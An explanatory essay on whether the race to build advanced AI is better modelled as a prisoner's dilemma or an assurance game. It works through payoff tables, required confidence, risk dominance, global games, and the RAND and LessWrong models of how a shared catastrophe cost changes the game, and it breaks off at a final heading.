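# Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game: which model fits the AI race, and how one can turn into the other

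## The two games and how they differ

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two of its simplest models, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, describe parties who would all do better if they all held back than if they all competed, but who may compete anyway. Either model could fit the race to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), in which companies and governments fear that if they are cautious, somebody less cautious will take the lead. The models differ in why everyone might end up racing and in how to remedy it.

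Consider two AI developers, A and B, who must each choose without seeing the other's choice. To restrain is to pause, slow down or accept costly safety work. To race is to do none of these. If the two developers are in the same position, four numbers cover everything that can happen to either of them:

- R is a developer's payoff when both restrain.
- T is its payoff when it alone races.
- P is its payoff when both race.
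- S is its payoff when it alone restrains.

The letters stand for reward, temptation, punishment and sucker's payoff. Each payoff is an expected value that includes everything the developer cares about, such as money, prestige, the chance of a disaster and the welfare of other people. A developer who cares about others has different payoffs from one who doesn't, so the model does not require anyone to be selfish.

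A developer's best reply is the choice that gives it the best result, taking the rival's choice as fixed. A choice is dominant if it is the best reply whichever choice the rival makes. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither developer would gain by changing only its own, though the result may be bad for both.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, as with T = 66, R = 60, P = 50 and S = 34. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

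| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| A races | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

If B restrains, A gets 60 by restraining and 66 by racing. If B races, A gets 34 by restraining and 50 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy, and A does not need to predict what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so it races too. Each gets 50, although each would have got 60 if both had restrained. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, because in every other cell at least one developer gains by switching to racing.

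Talking beforehand does not remove the problem, because A would still gain 6 points by racing even if A fully believed B's promise to restrain.

### The assurance game

An assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, has R > T, P > S and R > P. For example, R stays at 60 but T falls to 51, P to 35 and S to 19 if the danger of a catastrophe lowers each developer's payoff by another 15 points when either of them races.

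| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| A races | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

If B restrains, A now gets 60 by restraining and 51 by racing, so it should restrain. If B races, A gets 19 by restraining and 35 by racing, so it should race. A therefore has no dominant choice, and its best reply is to do whatever B does. The same is true for B, so the game has two equilibria. Either both developers restrain and get 60 each, or both race and get 35 each.

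Mutual restraint is each developer's first choice among all four outcomes, but A may still fear that B will defect. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave several reasons: B may not understand the situation, may fail to control an impulse, or may itself doubt that another party is reliable. Voicing such a suspicion makes matters worse, because those who hear it have more reason to expect defection and therefore to defect themselves. How much confidence A needs before restraint is worth the risk depends on the sizes of the four payoffs as well as their order.

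### Would one exploit a rival's restraint?

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems and their operators, uses the terms "greed" and "fear" for the two comparisons that each developer makes. Greed is T − R, the gain from racing against a rival who shows restraint. Fear is P − S, the gain from racing against a rival who races. Greed is 6 in the first table and −9 in the second, while fear is 16 in both.

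In both games, a developer fears holding back while its rival races. The games differ in whether T, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, is greater than R, the payoff when both hold back. Which game a real race is therefore depends on what a developer would do if it were certain that its rival was holding back. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the developer would use the opening to get ahead, and an assurance game if it would hold back too.

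This makes it hard to tell from developers' behaviour which game they are playing. In both games, two developers racing at full speed are at an equilibrium, and each can truthfully say that it dare not stop alone. Such a statement shows that P is greater than S, but not whether T is greater than R.

Jervis reproduces an example of the gap, a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered three cases. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable expense. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be lost. The memorandum favoured building but did not mention the case in which neither side built, an omission that in Jervis's view strongly biased the analysis. It makes a fair argument that P was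 better than S, but it never compares T with R, so a reader cannot tell whether Britain would have built a railway if it had been sure that Russia would not.

### Deadlock, Harmony and Chicken

An argument about AI racing can also turn out to be an argument for one of three other games.

In Deadlock the order is T > P > R > S, so racing is best whatever the rival does, and both developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Two developers might be in this position if they thought the technology was safe and delay was harmful.

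In Harmony, restraint is best whatever the rival does, so R > T and S > P. A developer with these payoffs would hold back even if its rival raced, for instance because it thought the added danger of a second racer outweighed the benefit of keeping pace.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Its payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P. Each developer wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races, so at either equilibrium one of them races and the other doesn't.

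| Game | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (R > P) | positive | positive | both race |
| Deadlock (P > R) | positive | positive | both race |
| Assurance game | negative | positive | both restrain; both race |
| Chicken | positive | negative | one races, the other restrains |
| Harmony | negative | negative | both restrain |

Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma have the same entries in every column, and the developers' behaviour would look the same in both. The games differ in whether the racers would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Clifton reserves the term "social dilemma" for games in which mutual restraint beats both mutual racing and restraining alone, at least one of greed and fear is positive, and 2R > T + S. The last condition means that two players do better by restraining together than by taking turns exploiting each other.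 Both numerical examples satisfy it, since 2R is 120 while T + S is 100 in the first and 70 in the second. Deadlock is not a social dilemma on this definition because P exceeds R, and Harmony is not one because neither greed nor fear is positive.

Clifton's agenda uses Chicken to describe how AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might rush to commit to a threat before the other side does, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver. If both drivers do this, they crash. Clifton also cautions that many interactions are too complicated for payoff tables like these. States on the edge of a conflict have private information, negotiate over long periods and watch one another to some extent, and a model with a single simultaneous choice leaves all of that out.

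### Where the distinction comes from

The story behind the assurance game is the older one. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined a party of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. In Jervis's retelling, a hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets something he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. Every hunter therefore has the same ranking: first the stag, then chasing a rabbit while the others wait, then everyone chasing rabbits, and last waiting alone. That is R > T > P > S, the order of the second table. (The definition of an assurance game leaves the order of T and P open.)

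The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment in January 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had the same two subjects play a small game a hundred times. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that the stakes were in pennies and differed between the players. R, T, P and S were ½, 1, 0 and −1 for one player and 1, 2, ½ and −1 for the other. Both sets have the order of a prisoner's dilemma. Playing the equilibrium in every round would have earned the first player nothing and the second 50 cents, while cooperating in every round would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

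Flood and Dresher saw their results as evidence against the theory that people choose equilibrium strategies. John Nash, the mathematician after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, not a hundred separate tests. The detailed record covers only one pair, so it could not have settled the question, though Roth notes that later experimenters have found the same middling level of cooperation many times. In an anecdote reprinted by Econlib (2013), Barkley Rosser says that one of the subjects was the economist Armen Alchian, and that he was slow to reciprocate the other player's first attempts to cooperate. Albert Tucker, Nash's professor, later named the game the prisoner's dilemma, after two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess or stay silent.

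The economist Amartya Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, formally distinguished the two games while studying how much a society should save and which policies might bring it to do so. As Hammond (2008) summarises it in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Sen's "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which defecting is dominant although everyone would prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. In his "assurance problem", cooperating is the best reply when all the others cooperate. Defecting is still better in every other case, so cooperation is hard to sustain in a large group, where doubt about a single member is enough to undermine it. With two players, the games differ only in whether the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) is higher or lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R).

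Jervis brought both games to the study of international politics. He was writing about the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain between the wars needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size would inevitably threaten any other country with a coast or colonies. Jervis distinguished the games by the players' reasons to defect, which are only defensive (fear) in the stag hunt but also offensive (greed) in the prisoner's dilemma. He thought international politics was more complicated than Rousseau's stag hunt, even among states content with what they had. A government that sincerely supports the status quo cannot bind its successors to it, so rivals have to allow for a later change of policy.

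### Why the label matters

If an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma that the developers play once, assuring A that B will show restraint doesn't give A a reason to do the same. Let q be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. With the numbers above, A gains 6 points by racing instead of restraining itself if B restrains itself, and 16 if B races, so A's expected gain from racing is 6q + 16(1 − q). This is positive for every q from 0 to 1, so racing is still A's best choice after an inspection that only confirms B's restraint.

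Removing the option to race or changing its payoff can help. Jervis points out that each player in a prisoner's dilemma would give up its own power to defect if the others lost theirs too, so the parties may well consent to enforcement against themselves. A large enough penalty for racing would also work. A five-point penalty would lower T to 61, and racing would remain dominant. A seven-point penalty would lower T to 59, below R, and the developers would then be in an assurance game. In Hammond's view, a utilitarian should aim for this kind of conversion in any isolation paradox, and he considers changing the players' beliefs as well as their preferences.

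In an assurance game, no penalty is needed to make restraint worthwhile. Each developer already prefers to restrain if the other will, but it needs a good reason to expect that. An inspection alone can therefore change its choice. Its confidence has to be justified, because a developer that restrains in the mistaken belief that the other will too gets 19, when racing would have got it 35.

Mistaking either game for the other leaves developers worse off. A developer that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game, and holds back hoping its rival will do the same, gets 34 while the rival gets 66. Two developers that mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma will see no point in seeking assurances, so they will race and get 35 each. They could have had 60 each under an arrangement that neither would have wanted to break.

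## How confident each side must be before it holds back

In an assurance game, holding back is the better choice only if the rival holds back too, so each side has to judge whether that is likely enough to justify restraint.

As before, let q be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. If A restrains, it can expect qR + (1 − q)S. If it races, it can expect qT + (1 − q)P. Restraining is better when

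q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

The left side is what A gains by restraining if B restrains, multiplied by the chance that B does. The right side is what A loses by restraining if B races, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for q gives the required confidence, the lowest probability of B's restraint at which restraint is A's best choice:

q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With payoffs of R = 60, T = 51, P = 35 and S = 19, R − T is 9 and P − S is 16, so q* is 16/(9 + 16), or 64%.

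| A's confidence that B restrains | A expects from restraining | A expects from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 35 |
| 50% | 39.5 | 43 |
| 64% | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| 80% | 51.8 | 47.8 |
| 100% | 60 | 51 |

A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should therefore race, even though it expects restraint and would prefer that both hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma in the first table, where R − T is −6, the same formula gives a threshold of 160%, which is impossible to meet because a probability can't exceed 100%.

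The formula leaves out R − P, the amount by which mutual restraint beats mutual racing. Suppose R and T both rose by 40 points, to 100 and 91. Mutual restraint would then beat mutual racing by 65 points instead of 25, but q* would still be 64%, because B's restraint would be worth 40 points more to A whether A restrained or raced. Doubling R − T to 18 would lower q* to 47%, and so would halving P − S to 8.

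### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a 1988 book on how players might choose among several equilibria, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two considerations that conflict here. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more from it. In the example, mutual restraint payoff-dominates because each side gets 60 from it and only 35 from the other equilibrium.

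Risk dominance depends on how much each player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. A developer that leaves mutual restraint loses 9 points, and one that leaves mutual racing loses 16. As van Damme and Carlsson (1993) explain in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-player game is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. Here that is mutual racing, with a product of 256 against 81 for mutual restraint. When the players are in the same position, a simpler test is which action is better for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to race or restrain. At those odds, racing is worth 43 and restraining 39.5. Mutual racing is risk-dominant whenever q* is above 50%, and mutual restraint whenever it is below.

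Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate risk dominance with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. You would both be better off if you both accepted, but you would need to be 90% sure that the other person would accept. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance by imagining an outside observer who doesn't know how confident each player is that the other will restrain, and so treats every level from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In the example, a developer restrains only if its confidence is above 64%, so the observer puts the chance of restraint at 36%. If the developers adopt the same forecast about each other, both fall well short of 64% and both race. Treating every level as equally likely is an assumption, and van Damme and Carlsson call the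 resulting rule somewhat ad hoc. Real developers usually know something about each other. By the example's calculation, they would race without that knowledge, and it would have to raise their confidence from 36% to above 64% for them to restrain.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A cannot estimate q from B's payoffs alone, because B's best choice depends on what B expects A to do. B restrains only if it is at least 64% confident that A will too. A must therefore judge whether B is that confident, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on. Doubt at any of these levels can be enough to make A race. For example, A may be sure that B would like to restrain and that B trusts A's intentions, but still race because it suspects that B may think A doubts B.

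*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) argues that the standard assumptions of game theory offer no way out of this circle, and that risk is only part of the reason. It uses a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Each player has a reason to choose High only if the other will, even though High looks like the obvious choice. Assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose either makes High the better choice, but the other player can reason the same way and will then choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption.

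Almost everyone who plays Hi-Lo in experiments chooses High, so people evidently find some way past the circular reasoning about what the other player will do. The assurance game is harder because a player who guesses wrong loses more by holding back than by racing, and choices in experiments are correspondingly more mixed.

### When each side sees the payoffs slightly differently

The regress has no natural stopping point if the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both developers know them exactly, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. In a global game, each player instead sees the payoffs with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme found in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that in games with two players and two actions, rational players must choose the risk-dominant action as this error shrinks towards zero.

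Suppose neither developer knows exactly how many points to subtract for the danger of racing (15 in the assurance game above), and each makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate.

1. If the danger cost less than 6 points, T would be above R and racing would be dominant. A developer whose estimate is below 6 therefore races, whatever it expects of its rival.
2. Now suppose A's estimate is just above 6. A would need almost complete confidence in B to restrain, but B's estimate could easily be below 6, in which case B will race. So A races too.
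3. B can follow this reasoning, so a developer with a slightly higher estimate also has to expect racing, and the range of estimates at which both race grows.

A developer whose estimate is exactly at the edge of that range thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below the edge. It can therefore be at most 50% confident that its rival will hold back, and it races if it needs more confidence than that. The range keeps growing until q*, the confidence a developer needs, falls to 50%, which happens when the danger is 22 points. At 15 points both developers race, although each is nearly certain that the danger is close to 15 and that both would do better by holding back.

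Above 22 points mutual restraint is risk-dominant, but the developers need not choose it in this example, because no amount of danger makes restraint the best reply to racing. The reasoning would work from the high-danger side as well only if the developers thought restraint might be dominant. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through a case in which either action might be dominant. Two people decide whether to make an investment that pays more if the other invests too, and each invests only if a private estimate of the return is above the level at which investing becomes risk-dominant. More accurate estimates do not move that level, so a "grain of doubt" about the other person has large consequences.

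Players can sometimes coordinate without common knowledge, and its absence does not always have the same effect. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) uses a more general version of the test above. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's part in it is the best choice whenever that player thinks the others are at least p likely to do theirs. In the example, mutual restraint is 0.64-dominant and mutual racing is 0.36-dominant. The paper shows that an equilibrium is the only one to survive if its p is below the belief potential, a number that depends on how the players' information is arranged. Racing meets this condition more easily because a 36% chance that the rival will race is enough to justify it.

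How well this applies to a real race depends on what the developers are unsure about. In the global game they are estimating the same thing, so A can infer something about B's estimate from its own. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with a story closer to Rousseau's, in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across a hare. A hunter who sees no hare learns nothing about what the others have seen, and need only worry about the small chance that they will desert. The stag hunt can then survive even where it would fail in the global game. They think the choice between the models has to depend on the case. Two companies with private estimates of how dangerous a new AI system is resemble the global game, while two companies that might each receive a tempting offer from an investor, unknown to the other, are closer to the hare story.

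The result is also simplest with two players and two actions. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, proves that with more players or actions, small errors still leave a single outcome, but that outcome may depend on the details of the errors.

### Occasional mistakes in a large population

Another argument for risk dominance works even if players don't reason about one another. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population in which strategies spread if they are doing well, while individuals sometimes switch at random. Most of the time the population follows one convention, meaning that almost everyone makes the same choice because almost everyone else does. Rarely, enough individuals switch at once to tip the population into the other convention.

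Imagine 100 developers who meet in pairs and have the payoffs of the running example. If all of them restrain, about 36 have to race by mistake at the same time before racing becomes the better choice for the rest. If all of them race, about 64 have to restrain by mistake before restraint becomes the better choice. When mistakes are rare and independent, 64 simultaneous mistakes are far less likely than 36, so the population leaves restraint more easily than it returns to it. As mistakes become rarer still, the share of time it spends racing approaches 100%, which makes racing what economists call the stochastically stable equilibrium. *Communication, Risk and Efficiency* lists models by Ellison and by Young, also from 1993, in which perpetual mutations likewise favor the risk-dominant equilibrium.

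The argument assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, however much they hurt the player, and that players respond to what others are doing now without looking ahead. In some models where players instead imitate the most successful individuals, the population settles on the payoff-dominant convention. The population can also take extremely long to switch conventions. If each of 100 developers errs 1% of the time, 36 simultaneous errors will in practice never happen, so a population that began by holding back would continue to hold back.

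A race between a few AI companies fits the model badly for another reason. If only two developers are racing and each responds to the other's last move, one mistake is enough to upset either equilibrium, so racing is no longer the harder one to upset. The evolutionary result is better evidence about customs in large groups than about what two or three rivals will do over a few years.

### The case for payoff dominance

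In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. They reasoned that risk matters only when players are unsure of each other, and that if one equilibrium is best for everybody, rational players can see that it is and have no reason to be unsure. Van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten knew this justification was questionable.

The argument seems stronger when the players can talk. If A and B agree to restrain, neither gains by breaking the agreement so long as the other keeps it. Some game theorists go further and apply the economist Thomas Schelling's principle of tacit bargaining, under which players who know they would talk each other into the better equilibrium can choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming the group is rational, when the question is what each individual has reason to do.

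In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann raised a different objection, which Gold and Colman set out. Suppose A promises to restrain. If A means it, A gets 60 if B restrains and 19 if B races. If A secretly plans to race, it gets 51 if B restrains and 35 if B races. A is better off in both cases if B restrains, so it would make the same promise either way, and B learns nothing from it. In Aumann's own example, which has payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, B must be 87.5% confident that A will restrain before it does the same, and A's promise cannot raise B's confidence to that level.

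The objection persuaded Harsanyi to drop the principle that payoff dominance comes first and to use risk dominance as his criterion. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he proposed measuring how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, then estimating from these measures how probable each equilibrium is. The solution is the most probable equilibrium, which may not be the one the players would prefer.

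Aumann's objection depends on T being greater than P. If a developer that races does equally well whatever its rival does, like a hunter who gets his hare regardless of what the others do, it gains nothing from a false promise, so B has less reason to disbelieve its promise. Rival AI companies are unlikely to be in that position, because a company that races would usually rather have the market to itself. Even where T is greater than P, the objection applies only to promises that a developer can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. It leaves open whether other kinds of communication can supply the missing confidence. Talk also does not always make payoff dominance decisive. In the model in *Communication, Risk and Efficiency*, communication allows players to move from one equilibrium to another, but risk dominance still affects the result.

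Gold and Colman defend choosing the better equilibrium in another way, through what they call team reasoning. Each player asks "What would be best for us, and what is my part in it?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" In the assurance game the answer is to hold back, and the regress never starts. But each player must know that the other reasons as a member of the same team, and Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show that rationality alone requires people to see themselves as a team. Two companies competing for the same customers, or two governments that see each other as threats, would need some other reason to do so.

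## How a shared catastrophe changes the game

The two example tables differ only in the 15 points that both developers lose to extra danger whenever either of them races. A model from RAND shows where the other numbers come from and how much danger it takes to turn one game into the other.

### Two prizes and a shared cost

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Keeping to the baseline is restraint, and accelerating is racing. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

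- A is the prize for developing AGI first. (A and B are prizes in this model, not developers.)
- B is the prize for coming second, since a country can still benefit from AGI that its rival developed.
- x is the chance that a country which restrains still comes first when its rival races. It is above zero but below 50%.
- c is the shared catastrophe cost, the loss that both countries should expect once either of them races. It covers the use of AGI to make weapons, loss of control over it, and war between great powers.

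If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI first. One of them always develops it, even if both show restraint, so restraint in this model means a slower and safer route to AGI.

The running example uses A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

| Payoff | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| R (both restrain) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 |
| T (it alone races) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 76 − c |
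| P (both race) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 60 − c |
| S (it alone restrains) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 44 − c |

Setting c at 10 gives the prisoner's dilemma from the first table, and setting it at 25 gives the assurance game from the second.

A country that races against a restrained rival raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 1 − x. That is an increase of 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. Multiplying the two gives the first-mover gain:

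m = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

In the example, m is 0.2 × 80, or 16 points. The country has to subtract c from that gain, because it would have avoided c by restraining, so T − R equals m − c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if m is larger than c. If c is larger, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Deadlock cannot occur if c is positive, because mutual restraint is then better than mutual racing by c.

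High stakes alone do not make the race a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI became 40 points more valuable both to whoever came first and to whoever came second, m would still be 16. A wide gap between the two prizes raises m, as does a strong effect of speed on who wins. If a restrained country had a 40% chance of beating a racing one instead of 30%, m would fall to 8, and even a catastrophe cost of 10 would then produce an assurance game. Abraham and colleagues mention that a follower might do better than a leader by building on the leader's work. If that made B larger than A, the gain would be negative, and restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

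The expected loss c is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 5% chance of losing 500 points and a 25% chance of losing 100 both make c equal to 25.

### Why mutual racing remains an equilibrium

In this model, a country does better to race if its rival is racing, however terrible the catastrophe. The country faces the whole of c whatever it does, so restraint would not make it any safer, and would cut its chance of coming first from 50% to 30%. P − S is therefore m, or 16 points, whether c is 10 or 1,000.

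Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how confident a country must be before it restrains, but the answer follows from their payoffs. With P − S equal to m and R − T equal to c − m, the formula for required confidence becomes

q* = m / ((c − m) + m) = m / c.

A country that races gains m whatever its rival does. It adds a loss of c only if the rival holds back, because a rival that races has already exposed both countries to the catastrophe. Holding back is therefore the better choice when the probability that the rival holds back, multiplied by c, is greater than m.

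| Shared catastrophe cost (c) | Game | Required confidence (q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | prisoner's dilemma | none is enough |
| 25 | assurance game | 64% |
| 32 | assurance game | 50% |
| 40 | assurance game | 40% |
| 100 | assurance game | 16% |

The game becomes an assurance game once c exceeds 16, but mutual restraint is risk-dominant only above c = 32, twice the first-mover gain. Between 16 and 32, each country would restrain if it expected its rival to do so, but would race if it thought its rival equally likely to race or restrain. The threshold of 32 matches the one in the global game, where 22 points of danger were added to a starting cost of 10.

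The result depends heavily on the assumption that a single racer creates all the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one, and that this would change the game. Suppose c is 25 with one racer and a second adds 10. A country that joins the race still gains 16 points from its better chance of winning but loses 10 to the added danger, so P − S shrinks to 6 and q* falls from 64% to 40%. If the second racer adds 20 points, a country loses more than it gains by joining, and the game becomes Harmony.

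The same 20 points have a different effect when one country racing alone is fairly safe. With c = 10 for the first racer, T is 66, R is 60, S is 34 and P is 30. This is a game of Chicken, so neither country would start racing if the other already were.

So it matters how a second racer adds to the danger. It might make the first racer hurry or build a second system that could escape control. But if the first AGI settles the outcome and the leader would cut the same corners with or without a close rival, the second racer adds little danger and the original model is about right.

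### When a catastrophe also destroys the prize

In the two-prize model, the winner receives A and then loses c. A winner that has lost control of its AI would probably get no prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the internet forum LessWrong by the philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen, includes this in the payoffs.

The post responds to an argument by Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety concerns, that a treaty on AGI could not work the way nuclear deterrence does. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them. But Ash says that, for those who fear AGI, building it is the same as firing it, so a state that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that the deterrence calculation fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%.

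Papenhausen replies that building nuclear weapons and using them are different games. In a simple model of building them, a state loses 1 point by building a weapon and takes 2 from a rival that has none. The payoffs are then T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In the model of using them, each side can still retaliate after an attack, but with fewer weapons. A state gets 0 if nobody strikes, −2 if it strikes alone, −4 if both strike and −5 if only its rival strikes. This is an assurance game, and Papenhausen argues that the AI race can have the same structure.

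To restrain in his model is not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at all. If neither side builds it, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds alone is certain to win the race, and if both build, each has an even chance. The winner then keeps control of its AI or loses it. Four quantities fix the remaining payoffs:

- p, or P(doom), is the chance that the winner loses control.
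- W is the payoff from winning and keeping control.
- L is the payoff from losing to a rival that keeps control. It is normally negative.
- D is the payoff from doom, also negative. |D| is its size without the minus sign.

Racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − p|D|. The game changes when that falls below the 0 that mutual restraint brings, which happens when

P(doom) > W / (W + |D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1%. Ash's 50% is correct only for someone who thinks that doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. Papenhausen considers a ratio of nine conservative, since doom means losing all human control of the future and probably extinction. (His post uses the symbol q* for this threshold. It is a probability of doom, and has nothing to do with confidence in a rival.)

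Papenhausen says that once P(doom) passes the threshold, an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible in game-theoretic terms, and the hard part is verification and assurance. His payoffs also give a measure of that difficulty. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the required confidence q* is (1 − p)W divided by p|D|. This is the same ratio m/c, where the first-mover gain m is (1 − p)W and the catastrophe cost c is p|D|. A higher P(doom) now lowers q* both by making the prize less likely and by making the catastrophe more likely.

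If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, then q*, the confidence that the rival will hold back needed to justify doing the same, is 100% at a P(doom) of 10%, 63% at 15% and 44% at 20%. An agreement would therefore need complete certainty about the rival at the 10% threshold but would survive considerable doubt at 20%. Two people who put P(doom) at 11% and 20% would agree that the race is an assurance game, but the first would need 90% confidence in the rival before holding back, compared with 44% for the second.

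### Does the fear of losing matter?

Because L does not appear in the threshold, Papenhausen infers that Ash's worry about how terrible losing would be can never turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. He is right. The two games differ only in whether T is greater than R, and both are payoffs when the rival isn't building anything, so there is nobody to lose to.

The fear of losing does affect how much confidence a side needs. When its rival races, a side is certain to lose if it restrains itself, but loses half the time if it races too. Making defeat worse lowers S twice as much as P, so P − S grows. The table shows q* for different views of how bad defeat is, with doom still nine times as bad as winning is good.

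| P(doom) | Losing costs nothing | Losing as bad as winning is good | Losing 3 times as bad | Losing 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Deadlock | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 46% | 63% | 77% | 90% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% | 62% | 81% |
| 30% | 15% | 26% | 41% | 66% |

At a P(doom) of 20%, a side that thinks losing is three times as bad as winning is good needs 62% confidence instead of 44%. If it thinks losing is ten times as bad, it needs 81%. The required confidence never reaches 100%, however bad losing is, so the game remains an assurance game. But it can be higher than any practical inspection could provide.

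Ash's point about a rival that builds in secret therefore holds only in a weaker form. It is a good reason to demand strong evidence that a rival is holding back, but not to race against one that really is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Papenhausen also quotes, did not separate these two issues when he argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be unstable because of the incentive to race ahead "and the fear that others will act on this incentive". P(doom) above the threshold removes the incentive but not the fear, and the fear grows if defeat would be severe enough.

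Sides that see defeat as less harmful need less confidence. One commenter on the post thought the winner would be unlikely to wipe out the loser, and that if the two sides shared many values, most of the loser's values would probably still shape the future. If losing did no harm at all, 29% confidence would be enough at a P(doom) of 20%. But when P(doom) is below about 5%, the table shows a Deadlock, in which both sides prefer the race to a pause because each has an even chance of winning and loses nothing if the other wins.

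### How good winning is

The same commenter raised a more serious difficulty: the benefit of winning might be as large as the harm of doom, or larger. Doom would kill everyone alive, but the winner might direct the resources of the whole reachable universe towards its own values. The commenter at first set this aside because real leaders don't make decisions by utilitarian arithmetic, then noticed that ordinary self-interest can lead to a similar conclusion. An individual leader who gets superintelligence soon could live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

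Papenhausen answered that most decision-makers, at least in government, do not consider life extension, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected decision-makers to start considering it at about the time they started taking extinction seriously, because both ideas follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

If winning is as good as doom is bad, the race remains a prisoner's dilemma until P(doom) reaches 50%, and if winning is twice as good, until it reaches 67%. A leader who puts P(doom) at 20% is in an assurance game only if doom seems more than four times as bad as winning seems good. We therefore can't tell which game somebody is playing from their P(doom) alone. Papenhausen points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both given figures of 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible in principle by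 the company heads' own standards. That conclusion also depends on how much each of them wants to win, which Papenhausen fills in himself with his ninefold ratio.

The objection is strongest against a permanent halt. In Papenhausen's model, restraint gives up every benefit of superintelligence, so a leader who values those benefits more is more tempted to race. In the two-prize model, AGI still arrives if both countries restrain. A leader who hopes that AI will cure ageing might get the cure from a slower project, or even from a rival's. This extra value raises A and B together and leaves m unchanged, although the one-shot model ignores delay, which might matter a lot to an elderly leader.

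### The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

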